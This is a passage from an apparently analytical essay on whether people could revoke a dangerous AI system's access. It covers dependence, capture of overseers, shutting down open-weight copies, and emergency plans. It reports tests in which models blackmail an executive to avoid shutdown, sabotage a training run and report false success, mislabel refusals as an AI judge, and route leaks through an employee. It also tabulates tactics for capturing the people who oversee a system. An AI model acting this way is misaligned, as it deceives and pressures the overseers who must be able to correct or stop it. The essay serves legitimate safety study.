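Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep their formal powers. Politicians would still pass laws, but would rely on AI systems to recommend laws, draft them and even explain existing ones. Oversight boards would still meet, but might need other AI systems to help them understand the decisions under review. Citizens could vote to switch the AI systems off, but might then find that nobody knew how to run the government without them.

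Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy government to rescue people from an economy that no longer needs them moves the burden to the government. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone else, its citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on their work or taxes. Rules that require human oversight could slow the process, but the more such a rule reduces profits, the greater the incentive to get around it.

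This would be bad for humans even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. For the argument from revocability, it means that a system that later turned on people could start from a position they couldn't practically take away.

The argument is a forecast based on incentives, and it depends on AI becoming competitive with people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while institutions still needed human workers, those workers would keep their leverage. The Pentagon case supports parts of both views. Its rule of adopting new models within 30 days is the kind of competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe. But the military gave up the model its users preferred when political leaders ordered it to, so formal authority still mattered a good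 deal.

### Competing suppliers and planned fallbacks

Competition between AI companies also weakens entrenchment. Kane and Chaudhry report that on May 1, after the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier AI on its most highly classified networks to eight. In August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the military's general AI portal, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Michael called relying on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute. With eight suppliers, removing one should be far easier than removing Claude was. Kane and Chaudhry worry that the Pentagon hasn't increased its capacity to evaluate models to match, so it may know less about each one.

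Organizations can also prepare to do without a system. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallbacks, retained human expertise and tested transitions. For example, a hospital could use paper schedules one day a month. This preparation costs money even if the emergency never comes, and a competitor that skips it will have lower costs. A fallback must also be independent of whatever has failed. A second scheduling system that runs on the same AI model would not help if the model were the problem, much as the FAA's backup was useless once it had the same damaged files.

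A more basic objection is that a society might be unable to function without AI and still be able to remove any particular model that misbehaved, just as a city can't do without electricity but can survive the closure of any one power station. Dependence protects a model acting against its principals only if they need that particular model, or if the other models would misbehave too.

This is a good reply as long as the alternatives are trustworthy. If one model deceived its operators because of a training method that every developer uses, a competitor's model might do the same. The safe response would be to stop using all of them, at least for the most sensitive work. The Pentagon has never had to do that. A few of its staff went back to Excel, but most of Claude's work went to another AI model.

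## Influence over the people who hold the power to revoke

The military gave up Claude because political leaders ordered it to. An AI system might therefore try to keep its access by influencing the people who give such orders. Capture means having enough influence over the people entitled to revoke access to stop them from doing so. Unlike entrenchment, it can protect a system that would be easy to remove.

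An AI system could try at least five kinds of influence:

| Form | Example | What a failed attempt gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | The system persuades its operator that an alert is a false alarm | Little, since operators expect explanations |
| Benefits | It offers a manager money to ignore the alert | That it is trying to buy the decision |
| Threats | It threatens to publish the manager's private emails | That it is hostile |
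| Control of information | It leaves the incident out of its report | A lot, if someone checks the report |
| Loyalty | Its users campaign against its removal | Little, if the users act on their own |

A failed bribe or threat can cause the revocation it was meant to prevent. A system that nobody suspects therefore has good reason to prefer the other three options.

### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought a superintelligent AI would be safe in a sealed computer because its human gatekeeper could refuse to let it out. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a text chat with a gatekeeper who was sure they could refuse. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky couldn't offer real money or make real threats. In the first two games, the gatekeeper let him out. He then played three more for higher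 stakes, winning one and losing two.

The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else knows what worked. Five games with volunteers are very weak evidence about officials, especially as letting out an imaginary AI harmed no one, but they do show that some people overestimate their own resistance. In one respect, winning the games was harder for the AI than resisting real revocation might be, because the gatekeeper had to act for the AI to win, while a system that already has access keeps it if the person in charge does nothing.

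### Persuasion by argument

Much better evidence now exists, though it concerns political opinions and donations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had.

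The AI models moved people about 14 points toward the position the models argued for, compared with a chat about something unrelated. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points, even though they had picked the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Of people who opposed the proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person.

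The models seem to have won by writing more and replying faster. They replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were very bad at noticing false ones.

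In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI model increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, got a very different result from covert persuasion. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they set some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary). Other participants used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinion by 0.36 standard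 deviations. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert effect was 1 percentage point and the open effect was 21.

Both studies found that an open argument with an AI model can change minds, but the covert chatbot rarely got to argue. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it mentioned. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The arguments were probably too brief as well as too rare, since participants whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings heard over twice as many arguments, but their views shifted no more than other participants' did.

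Someone deciding whether to shut down an AI system may well ask the system what happened, in which case it doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. In a smaller test closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favorably. The conversations moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open argument about basic income. Hidden bias may therefore work fairly well once people have asked about the subject themselves.

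Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That would matter in an election campaign, but a system that needs access for two more days only has to keep its operator persuaded for that long.

### Benefits and threats

There is little evidence that AI systems could bribe the people who oversee them, but people have bribed trained officials. Aldrich Ames, a CIA counterintelligence officer, knew how foreign services recruit spies, yet he sold secrets to Moscow for more than $2 million between 1985 and his arrest in 1994. An AI system with cryptocurrency could offer a similar sum, though the official would have to believe it would pay. Some decision-makers wouldn't need a bribe. A leader who wanted the system's help with a coup, for example, would already have a reason to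 leave it running.

The best-known evidence on threats comes from tests that Anthropic published in 2025. A model working as a company's email assistant learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Many models from several developers threatened to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one version of the test.

The company and the executive were fictional, and the researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail was an obvious way out. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how AI characters behave in fiction. Its safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats, which hadn't prepared it to act as an agent. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other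 than Claude.

Later Claude models did much better. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models with broader training. It also seems to have behaved well partly because it recognized the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in an evaluation.

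None of these tests measured whether a threat would work, because there was no real executive to give in. A case from February 2026 offers a little evidence. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent because the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions. The agent then published an article attacking him. Shambaugh estimates in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. He acknowledges that a person may have told it to write the article.

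The attack didn't get the code accepted, but it caused Shambaugh several days of trouble over a minor decision about free software, and another volunteer might have given in to avoid that. An official with a secret to hide would be under much more pressure, though an employer can reduce that pressure by making sure someone else can take over the decision.

### Control over what people learn

An AI system doesn't need to persuade people to let it keep its access if they don't know that anything is wrong. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company and had objected to a training experiment. It secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 trials. In one of these, it zeroed out the files that were supposed to change the model, then reported that the run had completed successfully. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked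 whether the run had used the approved files.

That question worked because it was specific. A manager who had asked only whether the run went well would probably have got the same cheerful summary. But Gemini could have lied in its answer, so checking the files would have been safer than asking.

Many companies also use AI models to check what other AI models do, and the checker may have preferences about the outcome. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 records in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether the model had complied. The correct answer was always no, but the researchers told the judges that developers would use a "no" to train future models not to refuse.

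Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, its error rate fell to 17%. A stricter definition of compliance lowered the original 86% to 7%, mostly because the model then declined to answer, which at least alerts people to a problem.

Judges from other developers made far fewer such errors, which suggests using one company's model to check another's. But the researchers chose cases that Claude models tend to care about, so the other models might be just as unreliable on a subject that mattered more to them.

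### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many were furious, and some were grieving. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described relying on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how most users felt, but a small, vocal group can influence a company if many of its members are paying customers.

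OpenAI had a mild safety reason to prefer GPT-5 to GPT-4o. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that the company listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back anyway. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern.

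On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time, on 13 February. Users planned street protests at its headquarters, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and some built their own versions of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). A petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), asked OpenAI to publish the model, which would have ended the company's power to withdraw it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on schedule, but developers could still reach it through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use a model.

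OpenAI (2026) reported that by then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company had also made its newer models warmer and given users more control over their style. The loyalty of GPT-4o's users therefore delayed its removal from ChatGPT by about six months, but didn't prevent it. OpenAI was able to wait while people got used to a replacement, which it couldn't do in an emergency. But if there had been evidence that GPT-4o was dangerous, many of its defenders would presumably have stopped defending it.

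There is no sign that GPT-4o organized the campaign. A system that wanted defenders might recruit them deliberately, and one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues shows how that might look. Claude Opus 4.5, working as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, believed the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. After managers told it to drop the matter and software blocked its emails to outsiders, it turned to a nervous junior employee. It gave her evidence, told her what was at stake and promised its support. It then helped her write a question that would expose the problem, which she posted in a chat channel shared with researchers at other AI labs. Another AI model played the employee, so the simulation shows that a model may try to work through a person, but not that a real person would go along.

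### From changing a mind to stopping a decision

None of this evidence shows that AI systems can capture officials. The participants in the persuasion experiments discussed policies they had no power over, and they faced no consequences for being wrong. An official who leaves a dangerous system running could lose their job, or much more.

The stronger the evidence against the system, the more persuasion it needs to avoid being switched off. The hospital managers in the earlier example switch off their scheduling system once they think the chance of serious harm is above 5%. If they put the chance at 6%, a plausible explanation from the system might be enough to change their decision. If they have caught the system sabotaging patient records and put the chance at 60%, the same explanation won't bring their estimate close to 5%. Persuasion is therefore most dangerous early on, when the evidence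 is ambiguous and a false alarm is a reasonable explanation.

Training may help people resist an AI system's persuasion, but knowing that they are dealing with a machine is not enough. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. Labeling the messages as AI-generated made them no less persuasive, even though most participants believed the label. Velez and colleagues, however, cite research in which chatbots became less persuasive when people perceived them as politically biased, and in which a short lesson in AI literacy gave some protection. An official considering a shutdown knows that the system may have a stake in the decision, which is probably a more useful warning than a label.

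Officials can also refuse to talk to the system, which Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had agreed not to do. If they need its account of events, they could limit it to a short written statement. In the British experiments, AI models that had to write like people lost their advantage over the best debaters, but they still moved people by nearly 10 points. The limit would therefore only make the system about as persuasive as a very good human advocate.

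### One willing person among five

Revoking access often takes only one person, whereas capture may have to reach everyone who could do it. Suppose five people oversee an AI system. The system captures each of them with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and anyone it doesn't capture wants to revoke its access. Its chance of keeping that access depends on how many of them have to agree:

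| Rule for revoking access | Whom the system must capture | Chance that it keeps access |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can do it | All five | 0.5⁵ = 1/32, or about 3% |
| Three of the five must agree | At least three | 50% |
| All five must agree | At least one | 1 − 1/32, or about 97% |

The people are the same in every row, and the system is equally persuasive. Under the first rule, even a system that captures half the people it approaches will almost certainly lose its access. Under the last, one captured person can block revocation, so the system can concentrate on whoever seems easiest to influence.

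The 3% figure depends heavily on the five people being independent. If they all rely on the same report, one false report could capture them all. Suppose a false report does so 20% of the time, and that otherwise the system captures each person separately with probability 0.375, which keeps the overall chance for each person at 0.5. The chance that it captures all five is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁵, or about 21%, which is about seven times the original figure. Five people who ask the same AI model for advice may likewise provide little more protection than one person would.

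The rule also helps only if all five know there is a decision to make. If one of them can keep an alert from the other four, the system needs to capture only that person. When a monitoring tool flagged OpenAI's agents in June 2026, on-call staff decided that the run could continue. As far as anyone knows, nobody had captured them, but the case shows how much can depend on whoever sees an alert first.

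Letting any one of the five revoke access increases the risk of a mistaken shutdown. If each has a 2% chance per year of shutting the system down for no good reason, the chance of at least one needless shutdown is about 10% a year. For a hospital, that could mean canceled operations, and its managers might reasonably want two people to agree. If revoking access took two of the five, the system would have to capture at least four of them to prevent revocation, and the chance of that is 19%.

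Who can restore access matters just as much. If any one of the five can turn the system back on, a single captured person can undo a shutdown by the other four. It would be safer to let one person revoke access but require several to restore it.

Most companies don't work like this, because a senior executive can usually overrule everyone below. An engineer may be able to stop a model in seconds, but the shutdown lasts only as long as the chief executive supports it, so capturing the chief executive may be enough. The AI Kill Switch Act would add an outside decision-maker, the Department of Homeland Security, which would have to consult two other officials but wouldn't need their agreement. A system therefore couldn't block an emergency order just by capturing one of those officials.

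## Revoking access when many operators run the same model

A chief executive who switches off an AI model can stop only the copies that the company runs or licenses to others. If other organizations have their own copies of the weights, those copies keep running. Premise 4 of the argument from revocability, that the withdrawal would last, therefore depends on how many operators have to act and whether anyone knows who they all are.

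### Who has to act

| Situation | Who must act to stop the model everywhere | Does the developer know who they are? |
|---|---|---|
| One company hosts the model | That company | Yes |
| Several cloud providers host it under contract | The developer and every provider | Yes |
| The developer has published the weights | Everyone who runs a copy | Only the ones who advertise it |
| Someone has stolen the weights | The thief and anyone the thief has shared them with, or whoever can reach their hardware | Usually not |

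*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it has published that model's weights. People download the model over 3 million times a month, and there is no reliable way to stop them from using or sharing their copies.

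Fable 5 ran on other companies' clouds as well as Anthropic's own platform. Amazon's cloud business offered it in two ways (AWS, 2026). Anthropic therefore had to involve its partners to obey the US government's order of June 2026. A copy of Amazon's status notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) shows that by 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, about four hours after the order arrived, Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access for all users in all regions. Contracts made this fairly easy, since each provider knew whose model it was running and had a business relationship to protect.

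Nobody has that kind of relationship with everyone who runs an open-weight model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 11 companies that sell access to it, including Moonshot, Amazon and Databricks. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) found that 23 of the 29 providers it tracked in late 2025 offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. Neither count includes organizations that run a model only for themselves.

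A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, investigate abuse, update the safeguards and end access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer loses all of these abilities for each copy that someone downloads. Websites such as Hugging Face can take down the files, but this doesn't affect existing copies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still considers such removal a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Publishing a safer replacement doesn't remove the old model either. Li and colleagues found that customers kept using older versions after newer ones came out, possibly because they had already tested their software with the older ones.

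*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes precautions that developers can take before release. They can open access in stages, so that problems can show up while they can still stop, and they can watermark the weights so that a copy can be identified even after someone has modified it. A watermark would help investigators recognize a copy they had found, but it wouldn't help them find copies or switch them off.

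### The chance that everyone stops

Suppose that after a warning about a dangerous model, each of *n* operators independently has a 0.99 probability of stopping running it within a day. The chance that all of them do so is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 operators and 37% for 100.

| Operators | Comparable case | Chance that all stop within a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model that only its developer hosts | 99% |
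| 4 | Fable 5, on Anthropic's platform and three outside clouds | 96% |
| 11 | The companies selling access to Kimi K3 | 90% |
| 23 | The providers of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 in late 2025 | 79% |
| 100 | A widely used open-weight model | 37% |
| 1,000 | The same model, counting private users | 0.004% |

For a 99% chance that all 100 operators stop, each would need to be 99.99% reliable. Even 99% is too high an estimate for an operator that nobody knows how to contact, and far too high for a thief.

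Real operators aren't independent, so a government order that reached all of them would improve these odds, and an unconvincing warning would worsen them.

The *expected* share of operators that stop is 99% in every row. With 100 operators, an average of one keeps running the model. That could be a minor nuisance or a disaster, depending on what the remaining copies can do.

### When stopping most copies is enough

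Stopping most copies helps a great deal when the harm takes a lot of computing. Suppose an attack would take one copy 100,000 days, and the work divides easily among copies. Ten thousand copies could finish in 10 days. If operators stop 99% of them, the remaining 100 would need 1,000 days, which gives people much longer to find them. In the argument from revocability, partial revocation increases *T*, the time the system needs to do catastrophic damage, though it doesn't end the access window, *W*.

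Revoking access helps much less if the work has to happen in sequence. If each step takes a day and depends on the one before, 10,000 copies may be hardly faster than 100. Revoking access also fails if one copy is enough to do the damage, for example by giving a terrorist group weapon instructions that the model has already worked out.

Surviving copies may also multiply. If 1% of the copies survive and their number doubles every ten days, they return to the original number in about 66 days. Stopping most copies is then useful mainly because it gives people two months to find the rest.

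The share of operators who shut down can mislead about how much computing power remains. If one operator out of 100 carries on but owns half the chips, the shutdown has removed only half the computing power. An operator who defies the shutdown also needs a lot of memory to run a large model. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Small models are easier to hide but weaker. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best model that runs on a single server scored 10 points below the top of a capability index, and the best on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

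This is somewhat reassuring, but probably not for long. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, and models that fit on small machines keep improving too.

### Why operators might hold back

Money is the obvious reason to keep running a model, but it matters more to some operators than to others. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that Moonshot can keep selling access to Kimi K3 even after other companies host it. Moonshot would lose a major product if it stopped running the model. A cloud provider that offers many models could move its customers to another one and might lose very little.

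Operators may also doubt the warning. Anthropic obeyed the June order, but said in a statement that day that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem. A foreign company running the same model, with no legal duty to obey, would have had little reason to switch it off. The evidence might be classified or explain how to misuse the model, so a government could have good reasons not to share the details that would persuade other operators.

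Stopping is even less attractive when rivals carry on. The June order didn't apply to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, two of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, so Anthropic's customers could switch to them.

The same problem arises among operators of one model, and it is worst when a single remaining copy could cause the whole disaster. With ten operators, one operator's decision to stop running the model prevents the disaster only if the other nine also stop. If it thinks each of them is 99% likely to stop, there is a 91% chance that its own decision will prevent the disaster. If it thinks each is 80% likely to stop, that chance falls to 13%, while the revenue it would lose stays the same. Operators who expect others to keep running the model may therefore keep running it too. They have much less excuse to do so when the harm grows with the number of copies,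 because every operator that stops reduces the harm.

A government could deter operators from continuing to run a model by punishing those who do, but its laws reach only some of them. The US can order American companies to stop hosting a Chinese model, and can threaten foreign companies with sanctions. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

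### What happened with Conficker and PlugX

Computer security experts have already tried to stop software that was running on millions of machines in many countries. The Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, built one of the largest botnets, which are networks of infected computers that take instructions from whoever infected them. The infected computers looked for instructions at a changing list of internet domains. Early versions of the worm tried 250 domains a day under eight top-level domains, such as .com (Conficker Working Group, 2010). Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organizations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group to block these domains.

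Conficker's authors responded by lengthening the worm's list of domains. On 4 March 2009, investigators discovered a version that would generate 50,000 domains a day under 110 top-level domains, starting on 1 April. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes how staff at ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, contacted every affected registry in those four weeks. Most were national registries, which, according to SecurityWeek, generally had no formal relationship with ICANN and were sometimes hindered by local laws from blocking domains. If each of the 110 registries had independently had a 99% chance of cooperating, the chance that all of them would cooperate would have been 33%. A single unblocked domain could have passed new instructions to some of the infected machines.

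A later review judged the group a success, according to SecurityWeek. But blocking the domains didn't clean the computers, and more than seven million systems were still infected in late October 2009, according to Senki's *Conficker Working Group* archive. The group did much better at cutting off something all the copies needed than at removing the copies one by one.

Someone may be able to disable software on many computers without having clear legal authority to do so, as with PlugX, a worm that spreads on USB drives. In September 2023, researchers at the security company Sekoia took over the one internet address that the infected computers contacted. They could have sent the worm a command to delete itself. Security Affairs reports that the researchers had seen about 2.5 million infections in over 170 countries, but left the decision to each country's authorities because of the legal problems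 with changing other people's computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infections and 22 expressed interest in a clean-up.

Twenty-two of 170 countries is only about 13%, even though the clean-up was free and nobody was defending the malware. The share of infections covered may have been higher, since about 15 countries had over 80% of them. Leaving the rest in place was risky because, according to the researchers' summary in Botconf's *Unplugging PlugX*, anyone who gained control of the address could have sent the infected computers new commands.

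In one way, a dangerous open-weight model would be easier to stop than these worms, because commercial hosts know they are running it, while most owners of infected computers didn't know about the infection. But Conficker and PlugX relied on domains or an address that outsiders could take over, and a copied model with its own hardware can keep running without contacting anyone. People also had to write each new version of Conficker, whereas a capable AI system might adapt by itself.

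### RAND's three last resorts

If operators can't or won't stop a dangerous system, a government might consider attacking everything the system runs on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organization RAND, examines three ways to do this. Vermeer assumes that an AI system has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens a catastrophe. The paper considers only options the United States could conceivably carry out alone and quickly.

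The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could create damaging voltages in electronics below. But the strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometers, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would also need to be spaced out in time, because the atmosphere has to recover after each one.

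Even then, the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field's strength tenfold, and large data centers may well have good shielding. The power grid would probably be damaged more, which could stop the AI system but would also cripple the people fighting it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option is probably not viable.

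A government could instead try to shut down the internet, so that the copies couldn't spread or coordinate. Vermeer considers three methods:

- The large networks that carry most traffic could withdraw the routes they announce to one another. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but many of these networks are outside the United States, and the government would need control of almost all of them at once.
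- The 12 organizations that run the root servers of the domain name system could switch them off. Nine have headquarters in the United States, so this is more practical. Stored copies of the records would keep most names working for about a day, though, and an AI system could use numerical addresses instead of names.
- People could physically disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are over 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still work.

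All three would only contain the system. People would still have to find and remove the copies, and organize this without the internet.

The last option is specialized software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the AI system needs, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete copies of the system. Hunter/killer AI could use whole data centers, while its target might have only the machines it could break into. But hunter/killer AI independent enough to win might itself be hard to control, and restricting it to keep it safe might make it lose. Vermeer thinks software is more likely to work than the other two options, but calls it highly speculative.

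The paper concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work against an AI system that had spread worldwide, so governments should concentrate on prevention and planning together in advance. This is a strong point against premise 4 in the worst case, but it has little bearing on milder cases. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centers, and says these would probably be better if people knew where the copies were. People usually would know this for a model that runs mostly at 11 known companies.

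### Chips that need a license

All of these plans require someone to act against every copy. The licensed chips that the Center for a New American Security proposed would instead stop by default, so an operator that ignored a warning would lose its computing power when its license ran out. If licenses lasted 30 days and expired at evenly spread times, half of the uncooperative operators' chips would stop within 15 days and the rest within 30. Weekly licenses would work faster, but a fault at the licensing office could then shut down hospitals and banks within days.

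Because a chip license covers the chip and not the model running on it, an operator could get a license for legitimate work and then run the dangerous model, unless the chip or an inspector could detect which model was running. The scheme also would not cover any chip sold before it began. Whoever issued the licenses would have enormous power, which would make that office an obvious target for hackers, hostile states and AI systems.

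The technology needs work too. In mid-2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gave its lowest readiness grade to controls built into chips, location reporting by chips, and monitoring of ordinary people's computers. That grade meant that not even working prototypes existed. The paper gave its highest grade to controls at data centers, including kill switches for chips, and to tracking chips through manufacturers and distributors.

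Tracking shipments of AI chips could show governments where large numbers of them are, and therefore which operators to contact first. It wouldn't stop anything by itself, and smugglers would try to avoid it. Governments would also need access to data centers in other countries, or partners there willing to act. But tracking could begin with existing technology, and the paper urges governments to start soon because tracking will get harder as chips spread.

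### Plans for an emergency

Operators and governments would act faster if they had already agreed on what to do. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that AI companies' safety frameworks contained no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. They recommend a shared definition of loss of control, set procedures for raising the alarm, and regular exercises. RAND has run one such exercise four times. In Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), *Infinite Potential*, participants play the US president's top security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. An exercise for one government can't test whether others would cooperate. Somani and colleagues also warn that, even with preparation, containment may fail if a system gains control of enough resources before anyone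 notices.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes different plans for accidents and for deliberate resistance. Accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to follow, would trigger automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when stock prices crash. These are fairly cheap and could be in place now. If a system resists, governments would first isolate particular machines, then shut down networks and computing centers, and finally cut off electricity. Cutting off electricity could kill people who depend on medical equipment, so leaders might put it off too long. Gruetzemacher therefore wants countries to prepare their food, medicine and power supplies for a shutdown, which would make leaders more willing to order one.

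These plans also have to cover restoring networks and power. Gruetzemacher warns that a system could leave dormant copies on scattered devices, and that restoring service before people have removed them would undo the shutdown. Each day of waiting would cost every operator money, and no operator could be sure that the others had removed all the copies from their machines.

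## Dependence on infrastructure that people run

Suppose people have lost every way to revoke an AI system's access. Its copies run on machines whose operators can't or won't stop them, and no chip license is about to expire. The copies still need people to keep the electricity, cooling and chips working. Premise 1 of the argument from revocability covers this case because it includes dependence on people to keep things working.

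If those people stopped work, some of what the system needs would fail within hours, while other parts would last for years.

### How long each layer lasts unattended

The best estimates of how long electricity would last without people come from SDStaff Una's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a serious answer to a reader's joke question that draws on Una's many months in power-plant control rooms. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) covers backup generators and microgrids (small local grids). Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* reports the fuel supply at data centers.

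| Layer | How long it would last with nobody there | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal power plant | 12 to 18 hours | Alarms that nobody answers, or empty coal bunkers |
| Gas power plant | 1 to 3 days | Falling pressure in the pipeline |
| Nuclear power plant | A few days to a week | A step that requires an operator |
| Hydroelectric plant | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |
| Most of the US and Canadian grid | About 24 hours | Failures that spread from plant to plant |
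| Diesel generators at a data center | 1 to 4 days | Lack of fuel or maintenance |
| Microgrid with solar panels and batteries | Days, possibly years | Wear |
| Cooling | No longer than the power | Pumps and fans that stop |
| AI chips, if power and cooling continue | Half still working after 1 to 11 years | Faults that nobody repairs |
| Chip factories and mines | Output stops almost at once | Machines that need workers |

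The grid would fail before most of its power plants had to shut down, because each plant that shuts down puts more strain on the others. Una's column is outdated, since it says coal supplies half of American electricity, far more than it does now. Its 24-hour figure is a guess, but National Geographic also expects fossil-fuel plants to shut down within a day.

Data centers have their own generators, which according to Latitude Media can run for up to 96 hours on fuel stored on site. But National Geographic says most backup generators would stop after a day or two with nobody to refill the tanks and check the oil. It was writing about places such as hospitals and military bases, so a data center's generators may last longer.

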